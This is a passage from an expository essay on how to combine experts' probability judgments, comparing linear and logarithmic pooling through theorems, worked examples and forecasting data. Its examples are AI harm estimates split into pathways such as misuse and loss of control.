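Dietrich and List build their proof on this equation. If every expert gives the third outcome zero probability, the equation reduces to the two-outcome one, so f(x + y) = 1 − f(1 − x − y). f(x) + f(y) also equals 1 − f(1 − x − y) by the three-outcome equation. Therefore f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and f must be a weighted average.

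The geometric mean of odds fails this test in the basic example, where the separately pooled probabilities for misuse, loss of control and no harm sum to 0.925 instead of 1. A team could use it for years on yes/no questions about harm and find no inconsistency until someone splits harm into two events.

### What happens without zero preservation

Without zero preservation, one more ingredient can enter the pool. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, showed that a rule with the marginalization property must then have the form

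F(P₁, …, Pₙ) = w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ + (1 − w₁ − … − wₙ)Q,

where Q is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the experts' answers. Like McConway's theorem, this needs at least three outcomes. Q might represent the analyst's own view, or a uniform distribution that keeps every pooled probability above zero. If every expert gives an event zero, whatever probability the pool still gives it comes from Q.

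Suppose an analyst gives Q a weight of 0.1 and each of our two experts 0.45. The experts together contribute 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 to the pooled probability of harm, however harm is subdivided. Suppose also that the analyst makes Q uniform over the listed events. With only "harm" and "no harm" on the list, Q gives harm a probability of 1/2, so the pooled probability is 0.18 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.23. Splitting harm into misuse and loss of control raises Q's probability of harm to 2/3 and the pooled probability to about 0.247.

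| Events on the list | Q's probability of harm | Pooled probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm, no harm | 1/2 | 0.230 |
| Misuse, loss of control, no harm | 2/3 | 0.247 |
| Ten pathways to harm, no harm | 10/11 | 0.271 |
| Harm, two kinds of no harm | 1/3 | 0.213 |

This is consistent with Genest's theorem, which requires a single Q, because "uniform over the list" is a different distribution for each list. To keep the property, the analyst has to choose Q once, on the most detailed list, and add up its probabilities whenever events are merged. If Q gives misuse 0.25, loss of control 0.25 and no harm 0.50, each pathway has a pooled probability of 0.115, and the two add up to 0.23, the same as on the unsplit list.

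The shift differs from the one under the logarithmic pool in that splitting harm raises the pooled figure, and does so even when the experts agree about everything. The effect can also be proportionally much larger for a rare harm. If both experts give harm a probability of 0.001, the pooled figure rises from 0.051 on the unsplit list to 0.068 on the split one. Almost all of each figure comes from Q.

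Genest's form allows negative weights, provided that the weights of any subset of the experts sum to between −1 and 1. With three outcomes, one expert and a uniform Q, an analyst could use 1.5Q − 0.5P₁. If the expert is certain of misuse, this gives misuse zero and the other two outcomes 0.5 each. These probabilities are valid, though undesirable. Q must give every outcome enough probability to offset the subtraction, so with m outcomes a single expert's weight cannot fall below −1/(m − 1), a limit that approaches zero as m grows. For continuous quantities, Koliander and colleagues prove that negative weights are impossible.

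### When the experts answer only some questions

McConway's theorem assumes that the rule covers every event we can build from the list with "or" and "and". Real surveys often cover only a handful of events and none of their combinations. Dietrich and List use the example of a panel that gives probabilities for a blizzard and for an interest-rate rise. The panel may have no interest in "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise", or may be unable to judge its probability, which also depends on how the two events are related.

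They therefore study agendas, which are sets of events that contain the opposite of each member. They keep the requirement that the pooled probability of each event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and ask which agendas force the pool to be linear. The answer depends on how the events are logically connected and on which kinds of agreement among the experts the pool must preserve.

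An agenda that Dietrich and List call nested always allows some nonlinear pooling rules. For example, a survey that asks only whether damage will exceed $1 billion and whether it will exceed $10 billion has a nested agenda, because any damage above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. Suppose two experts both give 0.20 for the lower threshold, but one gives 0.18 for the higher threshold and the other gives 0.02. The geometric mean of odds gives pooled probabilities of 0.20 and 0.063, which are coherent. Adding more thresholds cannot change the 0.20, since the analyst pools each threshold separately.

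The problem returns if someone also asks about damage between $1 billion and $10 billion. Subtracting the two pooled figures gives 0.137, but pooling the experts' own probabilities for that range, 0.02 and 0.18, gives 0.063. A linear pool with equal weights gives 0.10 by either method.

Nonlinear rules are also possible when two events can happen together or separately. If the survey asks only about misuse and about loss of control, and allows both to occur, then any two pooled probabilities are compatible with some joint distribution. Dietrich and List prove this with a crude rule that copies the first expert's answer if it is 0 or 1 and otherwise returns 1/2. The rule is coherent for two such events and is not a weighted average.

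With three such events, whether pooling must be linear depends on how much agreement the pool must preserve. Suppose one expert gives the events probabilities of 0.18, 0.02 and 0.80, and another gives 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80. Each expert's probabilities sum to one, so each might privately be certain that exactly one of the events will happen. Dietrich and List's strongest requirement, consensus compatibility, is that if every expert's probabilities are consistent with being certain of something, the pooled probabilities must be too. Here, the pooled probabilities must therefore also sum to one. Under the geometric mean of odds they sum to 0.925, and in general only linear pooling meets the requirement. Dietrich and List consider this requirement less compelling than preserving certainties that the experts have stated. Someone who rejects it can still pool three logically unconnected events nonlinearly.

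The events in a survey about AI harm are likely to be more tightly connected. Suppose the survey asks about misuse, loss of control and "harm", defined as at least one of the two. "Harm", "no misuse" and "no loss of control" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. For an agenda with this kind of connection, a weaker requirement is enough to force linearity. The requirement is that if every expert could be certain of one event given another, the pool must leave that conditional certainty possible too.

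With the numbers from the basic example, the geometric mean of odds gives harm a probability of 0.20 but misuse and loss of control only 0.063 each. The probability that at least one of two events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, which here is 0.126. So the pooled figures are incoherent even though the survey never says that the pathways are mutually exclusive.

Dietrich and List also show that a pool can go wrong if it respects only the certainties that experts state directly. In one of their constructions, there are four possible outcomes, and experts give probabilities only for pairs, such as "the first or the second". The rule computes the linear pool x for each pair and replaces it with 4(x − ½)³ + ½. Suppose every expert gives the four outcomes probabilities of 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The rule is coherent and preserves certainty about every pair, yet the pooled values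 imply a probability of 0.19 for the first outcome, which every expert has ruled out. The weak requirement allows this because the experts were never asked about that outcome by itself.

If the agenda contains every "or" and "and" combination of its events, these distinctions disappear. Dietrich and List's results then reduce to the classic theorem, and the only remaining condition is that the agenda have more than four events. A yes/no question has four (harm, no harm, the certain event and the impossible one), while a question with three outcomes has eight. A modeller who pools a few basic events and calculates the rest (premise-based pooling) has to check which of these cases applies.

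### What "only linear pooling" means

A pooling rule takes any set of expert distributions over mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, and combines them into one distribution. When there are at least three outcomes, the rule has both the marginalization property and zero preservation if and only if it is a weighted arithmetic average with fixed, non-negative weights that sum to one.

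The claim does not determine which weights to use. A rule that gives one expert a weight of 1 and ignores everyone else meets every condition. Koliander and colleagues list twelve properties that people might want from a pooling rule. This rule has ten of them, which they take as a warning that a rule with many desirable properties may still be useless. The theorem does require the weights to be the same for every event, which matters in models with conditional steps. It also excludes weights that the analyst adjusts in response to the experts' answers, even if the final calculation looks like an average.

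The theorem is about pooling rules, so a single figure cannot confirm or refute it. A rule has the marginalization property only if it gives the same total before and after a split for every set of answers, and the logarithmic pool does so only for some sets. The logarithmic pool is also undefined for some combinations of zeros, but that does not explain its failure in the basic example, where neither expert gives a zero.

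The theorem does not show that linear pooling produces more accurate probabilities. It shows only what follows if splitting an event must not change the pooled probabilities, and it does not justify that requirement.

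## Whether to insist that splitting must not matter

McConway's theorem implies that an analyst who insists that splitting an event must not change its pooled probability has to use a linear pool. Dropping that requirement allows other rules, but the event's total probability then depends partly on the list of events. The arguments for the requirement mostly concern how people use the total, while the arguments against it mostly concern information that the total leaves out.

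### Steering and comparing totals

The analyst draws up the list of events and can therefore steer any total that depends on it. Under the logarithmic pool, splitting "harm" along a question that divides the experts lowers the pooled probability of harm, and splitting "no harm" in the same way raises it. Neither split looks improper, because there is usually a defensible reason to ask for more detail.

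Fixing the list before the experts answer limits this within one project, but doesn't help compare models that different teams built. Suppose one team asks two experts for the probability of harm from System X, without splitting harm, and both answer 0.20. Another team asks the same experts about System Y. Both put the probability of harm at 0.25, but this team splits harm into two pathways, which one expert divides 90:10 and the other 10:90. The logarithmic pool gives 0.20 for X and 0.17 for Y, so Y looks safer even though both experts think it is more dangerous. The linear pool gives 0.20 for X and 0.25 for Y.

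Another argument, from Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021), is that probabilities are the right scale for decision-making and log odds are not. For example, suppose misuse would cost $100 million and loss of control $1 billion. With the probabilities from the basic example, Expert 1 expects a loss of $38 million and Expert 2 expects $182 million, which average to $110 million. The linear pool gives each pathway 0.10, so its expected loss is also $110 million. The logarithmic pool's expected loss is $72 million. An organisation that budgets by expected loss would therefore get a different budget by pooling its experts' probabilities logarithmically than by averaging the experts' budgets.

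These arguments make a linear total easier to defend and compare, but not more accurate. An analyst can still influence the result of a linear pool by choosing the experts or their weights.

### Lindley's objection

The statistician Dennis Lindley rejected the marginalization property. He treated the experts' stated probabilities as data that a decision maker updates on by Bayes' rule. Kyburg and Pittarelli, in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, cite him for the point that the experts' full answers contain more information than their totals. The parts of an answer usually can't be recovered from their sum. A rule that must return the same total whether it is given the full answers or only their totals has to ignore the extra information.

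Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* uses a coin example to show how much this can matter. Two people share a prior over two tosses: 1/3 for heads-heads, 1/6 for heads-tails, 1/6 for tails-heads and 1/3 for tails-tails. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Each now assigns a probability of 2/3 to a match, but their combined evidence proves that the tosses don't match.

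The linear pool gives "match" a probability of 2/3 whatever the weights. The logarithmic pool does too if the list contains only "match" and "no match". On the full list of four sequences, however, each person has ruled out two, leaving only heads-tails. The logarithmic pool gives heads-tails a probability of 1, which is correct. Here, we want the total to change when we split the event.

The two experts in the basic example also agree on the total probability of harm but disagree about its parts. Whether the pooled figure should fall depends on why each expert gave one pathway a low probability. If Expert 1 has seen tests that make loss of control unlikely, and Expert 2 has seen security audits that make misuse unlikely, then harm is probably less likely than either of them thinks. But if they have read the same reports and interpret them differently, their disagreement about the pathways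 is no reason to lower the total.

Lindley's objection also gives the logarithmic pool less support than it might seem to. Under Bayes' rule, a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning more. If some possible answers would lower the probability of harm, others must raise it. A reply to Mennen's post points out that logarithmic pooling breaks this rule, because asking about more outcomes can move an event's pooled probability in only one direction.

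Suppose an analyst knows that both experts put the probability of harm at 0.20, and thinks there is an even chance that they divide it between two pathways identically or that one divides it 90:10 and the other 10:90. After the split, the logarithmic pool will give 0.20 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, an average of 0.165. An analyst who trusts those later figures should report 0.165 now, not 0.20. A defender of logarithmic pooling could accept this and treat the unsplit figure as a rough first answer that is biased upwards. But the same reasoning applies to the split figure, since the modeller could always split the pathways again.

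### The Nixon example

Kyburg and Pittarelli object to the property for a different reason. They point out that detailed answers may reveal that an expert is unreliable. In their example, Mr. X asks two professors he doesn't know, P and Q, whether former US president Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He suspects that professors are often eccentric, so he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and decides to disregard anyone who gives that a positive probability.

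| | New Jersey, extraterrestrial | California, extraterrestrial | New Jersey, human | California, human | New Jersey in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professor P | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Professor Q | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

If Mr. X sees only the totals, equal weights look reasonable, and the linear pool gives New Jersey a probability of 0.875. After seeing the full answers, he should give P all the weight, which lowers the probability to 0.85. If he kept equal weights in the linear pool, he would be ignoring what he has learned about Q.

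The example is weaker than it appears. The figure moves by only 0.025, and Kyburg and Pittarelli admit that the result stays "disturbingly close" to Q's answer. They also concede that people who believe in extraterrestrials may be good at keeping track of the celebrities they suspect. The example doesn't support the logarithmic pool either. Each professor gives zero probability to everything the other considers possible, so every product is zero and the rule gives no result.

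### Whether new weights are enough

A defender of linear pooling can reply that Mr. X can keep the rule and change only the weights. After reading the detailed answers, he can decide how much to trust each professor and use the same weights for every event. If he gives one professor a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, New Jersey gets 0.85 whether he pools the four-way list or the totals.

This works for Nixon, but it doesn't fully restore the marginalization property. The whole procedure, from reading the answers to averaging them, still gives 0.875 to someone who sees only the totals and 0.85 to someone who sees the detail. By McConway's theorem, no procedure that adjusts its weights in response to the answers can have the property. But the analyst can now see that the figure changed because Mr. X decided to ignore Q, and anyone who disagrees can dispute that decision. Under the logarithmic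 pool, a split moves the figure without anyone having made such a judgement.

A more serious limit of reweighting is that when the experts agree on a total, every set of weights returns that total. In the coin example, both totals are 2/3, so no set of weights gives zero. Reweighting can therefore use what the detail reveals about an expert's reliability, but when the totals agree, it can't use what the detail reveals about the event. To use that information, the analyst has to combine the evidence itself.

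An expert may also be unreliable about only one pathway. Suppose Expert 1 puts the probability of harm at 0.20. Expert 2 puts it at 0.60, but 0.55 of that is on a pathway that requires hardware the analyst knows will not exist in time. The equally weighted average is 0.40. Dropping Expert 2 gives 0.20 but also discards Expert 2's views on everything else. Giving Expert 2 a low weight for that pathway alone would break the theorem's requirement that weights be the same for every event, and the pooled probabilities might no longer sum to one. It is better to tell Expert 2 about the hardware. If Expert 2 then rules out the pathway and rescales the rest, Expert 2's total falls to 0.05/0.45 = 0.11, and the equally weighted average becomes 0.16.

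Mr. X decided how he would treat odd answers before he saw any, and other analysts could do the same. An analyst who changes the weights after seeing the pooled probability can steer the result of a linear pool as easily as one who splits events can steer the result of a logarithmic pool.

### Mennen and Sevilla on three outcomes

In 2021, Mennen and Jaime Sevilla disagreed about a small example in which the pooled probabilities depend on which events are listed. In the example, exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts considers a different outcome twice as likely as either of the others.

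| | Odds of A : B : C | Probability of A | Odds of A : not-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 2 : 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 1 : 1 |
| Expert 2 | 1 : 2 : 1 | 0.25 | 1 : 3 |
| Expert 3 | 1 : 1 : 2 | 0.25 | 1 : 3 |
| Geometric mean | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.333, or 0.325 from A : not-A | 1 : 2.08 |

Mennen presents this as an argument against averaging log odds. Pooled one at a time, A, B and C each get 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5% although one of them must happen. The same method gives "A or B" 67.5%, more than the 65% that A and B get when pooled separately and added. Any rule that treats the three experts alike and the three outcomes alike has to give each outcome 1/3, and averaging the probabilities does.

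Sevilla (2021), in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, puts the blame elsewhere. In his view, the error lies in reducing each expert's three-way odds to odds of A against not-A, and not in the pooling. He starts from how evidence works. If the prior odds of A, B and C are p₁ : p₂ : p₃ and the evidence multiplies them by e₁ : e₂ : e₃, then the evidence changes the odds of A against not-A by the factor

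e₁ / [(p₂e₂ + p₃e₃) / (p₂ + p₃)].

The denominator is an average of e₂ and e₃, weighted by the prior. Two people can therefore agree about what the evidence means for each outcome and still disagree about how strongly it supports A over not-A. In one commenter's example, a coin is fair, has two heads or has two tails, and one toss lands heads. This is evidence against a fair coin for someone who thinks the only alternative is two heads, but evidence for a fair coin for someone who thinks the only alternative is two tails.

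Sevilla is right about evidence, but an expert's probabilities are beliefs, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Expert 1 gives B and C 0.25 each and so gives not-A 0.50, whatever anyone else's prior is. Sevilla himself concluded, after a commenter's remarks, that summarizing beliefs and summarizing updates are different operations. His diagnosis therefore explains the inconsistency only if we treat each expert's opinion as an update to apply to some prior.

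Mennen concluded that the cause is the experts' differing beliefs given not-A, which affect the calculation on the long list but not on the short one, and Sevilla agreed. Mennen had first tested whether the cause could be a hidden prior. If averaging log odds assumed that everything on the list starts out equally likely, A would start at 1/2 on the short list and 1/3 on the long one. The same kind of assumption should make pooled forecasts of a continuous quantity depend on its scale, since a prior that is flat in dollars isn't flat in the logarithm of dollars. They don't depend on it, because changing the scale multiplies every expert's density by the same factor and, when the weights sum to one, multiplies the pooled density by that factor too.

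The affinity formula confirms this. Given not-A, the experts divide their probability between B and C 1:1, 2:1 and 1:2, which makes the affinity 0.96. Dividing the short-list odds by 0.96 turns 1:2.08 into 1:2, so the experts' disagreement about B and C accounts for the whole difference.

They did not settle which list to use. In practice, Sevilla favours detail. In a separate project on Bayesian networks, he got better results when he combined all the updates before collapsing outcomes. But he had no general answer for how much detail to use, and wrote that he was "quite confused" about what to recommend.

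### Which list a geometric pool should use

Pettigrew and Weisberg define geometric pooling relative to a list of events. The rule rescales the geometric means so that they sum to 1, which requires specifying the events to sum over. On this view, "the geometric pool of these experts' opinions about harm" is an incomplete description unless it includes the list. If splitting an event changes the total probability of harm, then the analyst has calculated two different pools, and the rule is not at fault.

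This is a fair defence against the charge of inconsistency, but the analyst still has to choose a list. Pettigrew and Weisberg compare three things a colleague might report after watching different tosses of the same coin.

The colleague might report a probability for every possible sequence of tosses. If the two people started with the same prior, the geometric pool then matches what they would believe if they shared all their evidence, as in the two-toss example. Pettigrew and Weisberg give this match little weight, because the harmonic pool does equally well here, and so does a crude rule based only on which sequences the colleague has ruled out. Also, a colleague who can list a probability for every sequence could more easily describe the tosses.

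Alternatively, the colleague might report probabilities for the coin's bias, meaning its long-run chance of landing heads. Suppose one person saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 30 in a different 100. Linear pooling gives a curve with two humps, one near 0.7 and one near 0.3, although the combined evidence points to 0.5. Geometric pooling correctly gives a single hump at 0.5, but the curve is the same as if one person had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it is less certain than 200 tosses justify. In general, if the two people saw k heads in m tosses and l heads in n, the geometric pool matches (k + l)/2 heads in (m + n)/2 tosses.

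Giving each of two people a weight of 1 instead of 1/2 recovers the full sample the first time they pool, but if they pool again after more tosses, the rule counts the earlier tosses twice. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, one person sees heads then tails, the other sees tails twice, and they pool after each round of tosses. They end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses, when they saw one in four. Weights of 1/2 keep the proportion of heads correct.

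The linear pool does well in the last case, where the colleague reports only the chance of heads on the next toss. If both people have seen large samples of equal size, their predictions are close to the frequencies they observed, so the average is close to the overall frequency. If they also share a prior from a broad family that includes the uniform one, geometrically pooling their distributions over the coin's bias gives exactly the linear average of their predictions.

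A lopsided example shows the difference between the lists. Suppose both people start with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, and one sees 2 heads in 100 tosses while the other sees 38 in another 100. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 0.029 and 0.382.

| Question | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool, two-entry list | Logarithmic pool, detailed list | All the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
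| Do the two tosses match? | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 (list of sequences) | 0 |
| Will the next toss land heads? | 0.206 | 0.12 | 0.206 (list of biases) | 0.203 |

On the second question, the geometric mean of odds is far off because it pools over "heads" and "tails", which don't show how the two people reached their predictions. Pooling over the biases fixes this. Splitting harm could only lower the pooled probability, but here it rises because the list of biases in effect divides both "heads" and "tails".

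In each row, the detailed list does better because it matches the structure of the evidence. The people ruled out sequences in one case and estimated a bias in the other. A longer list without that match isn't necessarily better, and a list of AI harm pathways might not match what the experts know. If an expert's opinion rests on a view of how often deployed systems fail, the coin results suggest asking for probabilities over possible failure rates and pooling those. Splitting harm into misuse and loss of control would capture nothing about that evidence.

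### Updating on shared evidence

The logarithmic pool depends on the list of events, but in return it has a property called external Bayesianity. This means that if all the experts receive the same new evidence and agree on how likely it was under each event on the list, the analyst gets the same answer whether each expert updates before the pooling or the analyst pools first and then updates the result.

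Suppose two experts give harm probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05 on a yes/no list, and a test result then arrives that is four times as likely if harm is coming as if it isn't. The result multiplies the odds of harm by four. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.54 if the analyst pools before updating and 0.45 if the experts update first. The logarithmic pool gives 0.43 in either order.

In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) argue that a group should update its probabilities by conditionalization, the ordinary Bayesian method. They extend a Dutch-book argument from individuals to groups. Such an argument shows that someone with a certain pattern of beliefs would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A linear pool with fixed weights doesn't update by conditionalization.

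Linear pooling gives the same answer whether the experts update before or after pooling if the weights change too. Suppose the test result had a probability of 0.8 given harm and 0.2 given no harm. Before seeing it, the first expert would have given it a probability of 0.44 and the second 0.23. If the analyst now weights the experts in proportion to those numbers, the linear pool of their updated opinions is 0.54, the same as pooling first. The reweighting makes sense because the first expert predicted the evidence better and so earned more trust. It suits an analyst who thinks one expert has roughly the right model but doesn't know which, which is also when Mennen says averaging probabilities is appropriate.

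Under the conditions of McConway's theorem, the marginalization property requires a linear pool, but a linear pool with fixed weights commutes with updating only if one expert has all the weight. The analyst therefore has to decide whether new evidence or a new list of events is more likely to cause trouble.

Even external Bayesianity depends on the list of outcomes. In the basic example, suppose a report arrives that is four times as likely under misuse as under any other outcome. On the split list, the experts agree on how strongly the report favors misuse, and the logarithmic pool gives harm a probability of 0.27 whether updating comes before or after pooling. On the unsplit list, the report multiplies Expert 1's odds of harm by 3.7, because Expert 1 thinks harm would almost certainly take the form of misuse, but it multiplies Expert 2's odds by only 1.3. If the experts update first, the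 pooled probability of harm is 0.35, but if the analyst pools first, there is no agreed factor to apply to the result. Sevilla's observation matters here because anyone who chooses the logarithmic pool for commuting with updating needs a list detailed enough for the experts to agree on how strongly new evidence supports each outcome.

### Accuracy on yes/no questions

Forecasting data offer another reason to use geometric averages. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared several ways of combining forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. They measured each method's accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds beat both the average probability and the median. An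 extremized version, which pushes the pooled odds further from even, did best.

Data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, support the same conclusion. The scores below cover 847 resolved yes/no questions, with a median of 78 forecasters per question.

| | Brier score, all forecasts weighted equally | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
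| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average probability | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule did. Evidence from an earlier, smaller study is less clear. Seaver (1978) tested 11 groups of four people on 100 trivia questions and found that the two averages performed about equally well, but the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the averages rarely differ by much.

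Part of the geometric mean's advantage may come from correcting the forecasters' habits. It usually gives a more extreme figure than the average probability, which improves the score when forecasters are too cautious. Metaculus users also tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes, and a rule that leans towards low probabilities corrects for that. An analyst who already knew the outcomes gave each rule the extremizing factor that best suited the Metaculus data. The two rules then had the same Brier score, but the geometric mean still did better on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

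The advantage of averaging log odds could also plausibly be real, because it gives more influence to extreme probabilities, which may come from better-informed experts. A commenter under Mennen's post simulated experts who look at the same developing situation at different, unknown times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. The commenter still thought averaging probabilities was probably better when adding several forecasts into a composite result, as a modeller does with pathways.

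Igor Douven found that communities of simulated coin-tossers were most accurate when they pooled geometrically and also overreacted to their own tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg ran their own version with 50 agents over 500 rounds. They explain that pooling among 50 agents reduces each agent's data to a fiftieth of its weight, and overreacting compensates for this. With five agents, the advantage of overreacting disappeared. We can therefore learn little from the result about how to pool the opinions of a small expert panel.

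None of this evidence directly tests splitting. The Metaculus questions were yes/no, and the method in Satopää and colleagues' study pools the log odds of one event at a time, so neither involved adding up pathways. The data support using the geometric mean of odds for "harm or no harm", but they don't show that 0.13 is a better figure than 0.20 after someone splits harm in two. Testing that would require pooling forecasts for questions with several outcomes at different levels of detail and scoring the same total each time. AI catastrophes are also much rarer than the events in these data, and forecasts of them can't yet be scored against outcomes.

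### Logarithmic pooling in a 2026 policy brief

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies these methods to AI. Lohn mainly proposes to stop relying on a single probability of catastrophe and instead ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against it. He recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who judge the same evidence.

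In one of the brief's examples, two experts put the risk at 0.15 and 0.20. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.17 and the linear pool gives 0.175, so the choice of rule hardly matters. The brief's example does not split the catastrophe into pathways. If an analyst split it into two, and the first expert divided the risk 90:10 between them and the second 10:90, the logarithmic figure would fall to about 0.11, below both experts' totals, while the linear figure would stay at 0.175.

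These experts disagree about the same evidence, and neither has private test results that make one pathway unlikely, so the drop in the total is hard to justify. The coin example doesn't support it, because there two people's separate observations rule out a match. External Bayesianity is a better argument for the brief's recommendation, since experts who share their evidence now will probably share new evidence later. But a footnote describes that property as getting the same result whatever order an analyst combines the experts in. The term usually means getting the same result whether the analyst pools or updates first. The property in the footnote wouldn't favour the logarithmic pool anyway, since a linear pool with fixed weights has it too.

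The choice of rule matters far more when experts disagree about the total. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.126 and the logarithmic pool is 0.018, a sevenfold difference before any split. A split with an affinity of 0.6 would lower the logarithmic pool to 0.011. An analyst who reports only one of these numbers has largely determined the result by choosing the rule.

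Lohn's proposal offers a way to learn about experts' reliability without splitting harm. Each expert can give three numbers that sum to one, for certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The answers (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) both correspond to a probability of 0.25, but an expert who gives the second admits to knowing almost nothing. An analyst could use the ignorance numbers to set the weights and then apply a linear pool, so that later splits would not change the total. If the experts have different evidence, the analyst can follow Pettigrew and Weisberg's advice about the coin and ask what they have seen, which is easier than working it out from their probabilities.

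## Pooling in a model with conditional steps

In the examples so far, each expert gives a probability for every event on a finished list. In many AI risk models, experts instead estimate steps: how likely an attempt is, how likely it is to succeed, and how much damage would follow. The analyst can pool each input across the experts and then calculate the risk once (node-by-node pooling), or calculate the risk from each expert's own inputs and then pool the results (pooling after propagation). With the linear pool, splitting an event is sure to leave the total unchanged only if the analyst pools each expert's whole distribution, with the same weights throughout. Node-by-node pooling doesn't meet this condition because it pools the inputs separately.

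### Why averaging each step changes the total

Suppose Expert 1 gives a 0.9 probability that an attack is attempted and a 0.1 probability that an attempt succeeds. Expert 2 gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both therefore put the probability of harm at 0.09. If we average each step with equal weights, we get 0.5 for an attempt and 0.5 for success, so the pooled probability of harm is 0.25, nearly three times what either expert believes.

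The gap is a covariance. Write aᵢ for expert i's probability of an attempt and sᵢ for that expert's probability of success given an attempt. Then

average of aᵢsᵢ = (average of aᵢ) × (average of sᵢ) + covariance of aᵢ and sᵢ.

Expert 1 is 0.4 above the average on the first step and 0.4 below it on the second, and Expert 2 is the reverse. The covariance is therefore −0.16. Adding this to the product of the average probabilities, 0.25, gives 0.09, which is the average of the two experts' products.

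The error can also go the other way. If one expert gives 0.9 for both steps and the other 0.1 for both, their totals are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Node-by-node pooling still gives 0.25. This pattern seems likely when some experts are more worried than others about everything, and the error gets worse as the chain gets longer. Suppose one expert puts an attack's overall chance of success at 0.59 and another at 0.03, which average 0.31. If the modeller splits the attack into five steps, and the experts give 0.9 and 0.5 for each step, their totals stay the same, but node-by-node pooling gives 0.7⁵ = 0.17.

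To keep the total at 0.09 in the first example, the pooled probability of success must be 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. We get this figure by weighting each expert's answer by the probability that expert gave to an attempt:

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

If the experts start with unequal weights, we multiply each expert's starting weight by their probability of an attempt. For later steps, we multiply the starting weight by the expert's probability that the attack reaches that step.

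Counting cases shows why this makes sense. In *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*, Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013) imagine experts who learned their beliefs from separate sets of cases, like doctors with different patients. If each expert reports the frequencies they saw and is weighted by their share of the cases, a linear pool gives exactly what someone who had seen every case would report. Suppose each of our experts has watched 1,000 criminal groups. Expert 1 saw 900 attempts and 90 successes, and Expert 2 saw 100 attempts and 90 successes. Together they saw 180 successes in 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.18. Expert 1 has more influence on the pooled probability for the second step because they saw nine times as many attempts.

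The 0.18 figure applies when an attempt occurs without being arranged, because the attempt is then evidence for the expert who expected it. If a company commissions a test attack against its own network, the attempt gives no reason to trust either expert more, because the company made it happen, so the equally weighted 0.5 is appropriate instead.

### Pooling one table at a time

Despite this problem, node-by-node pooling is an established procedure. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes a two-stage method from earlier work, in which a single diagram of causes and effects is chosen first and the experts' conditional probabilities are then pooled separately for each node. Pennock and Wellman call the second stage "family aggregation" because each node and the nodes that feed into it form a family. They show that essentially no pooling rule can both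 pool node by node and depend only on the experts' overall distributions.

The attack example shows why. Suppose the analyst asks first for the probability of harm, and then for the probability that there was an attempt if no harm occurred. Both experts answer 0.09 to the first question. Expert 1 answers 0.89 to the second, and Expert 2 answers 0.01. Node-by-node pooling now gives a 0.09 probability of harm instead of 0.25. The experts' beliefs are the same in both versions, and only the direction of the arrow in the diagram has changed.

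Pooling whole distributions avoids this but can add a dependence that no expert believes in. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two people agree that two events are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The linear pool gives a probability of 0.365 that both happen, while the product of the pooled probabilities is 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575. To represent the pool correctly, the diagram needs an arrow between the events, which neither person would draw.

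That arrow can be an improvement. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska construct a case where two events are slightly dependent, but each of two observers sees six cases in which the events look independent. The linear pool recovers the true dependence. Critics of such tests also argue that a pooled distribution isn't any individual's opinion and needn't behave like one, a view for which Dong and colleagues cite Lindley, and Genest and Zidek. Whether or not they are right, a modeller who deletes the extra arrow to keep the diagram tidy brings back the covariance error.

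### Successive steps and alternative pathways

Splitting an event into alternatives replaces a probability with a sum, and splitting it into successive steps replaces it with a product. The linear pool preserves sums. The geometric mean, before any rescaling, preserves products:

√(0.9 × 0.1) × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

An analyst who multiplies unscaled geometric means therefore gets the same figure for harm however many successive steps the model has. But the results aren't probabilities, because they don't sum to 1. The geometric means for an attempt and no attempt are both 0.3, which sum to 0.6. On the full list, the geometric means are 0.09 for a successful attack, 0.09 for a failed one and 0.30 for no attempt, which sum to 0.48.

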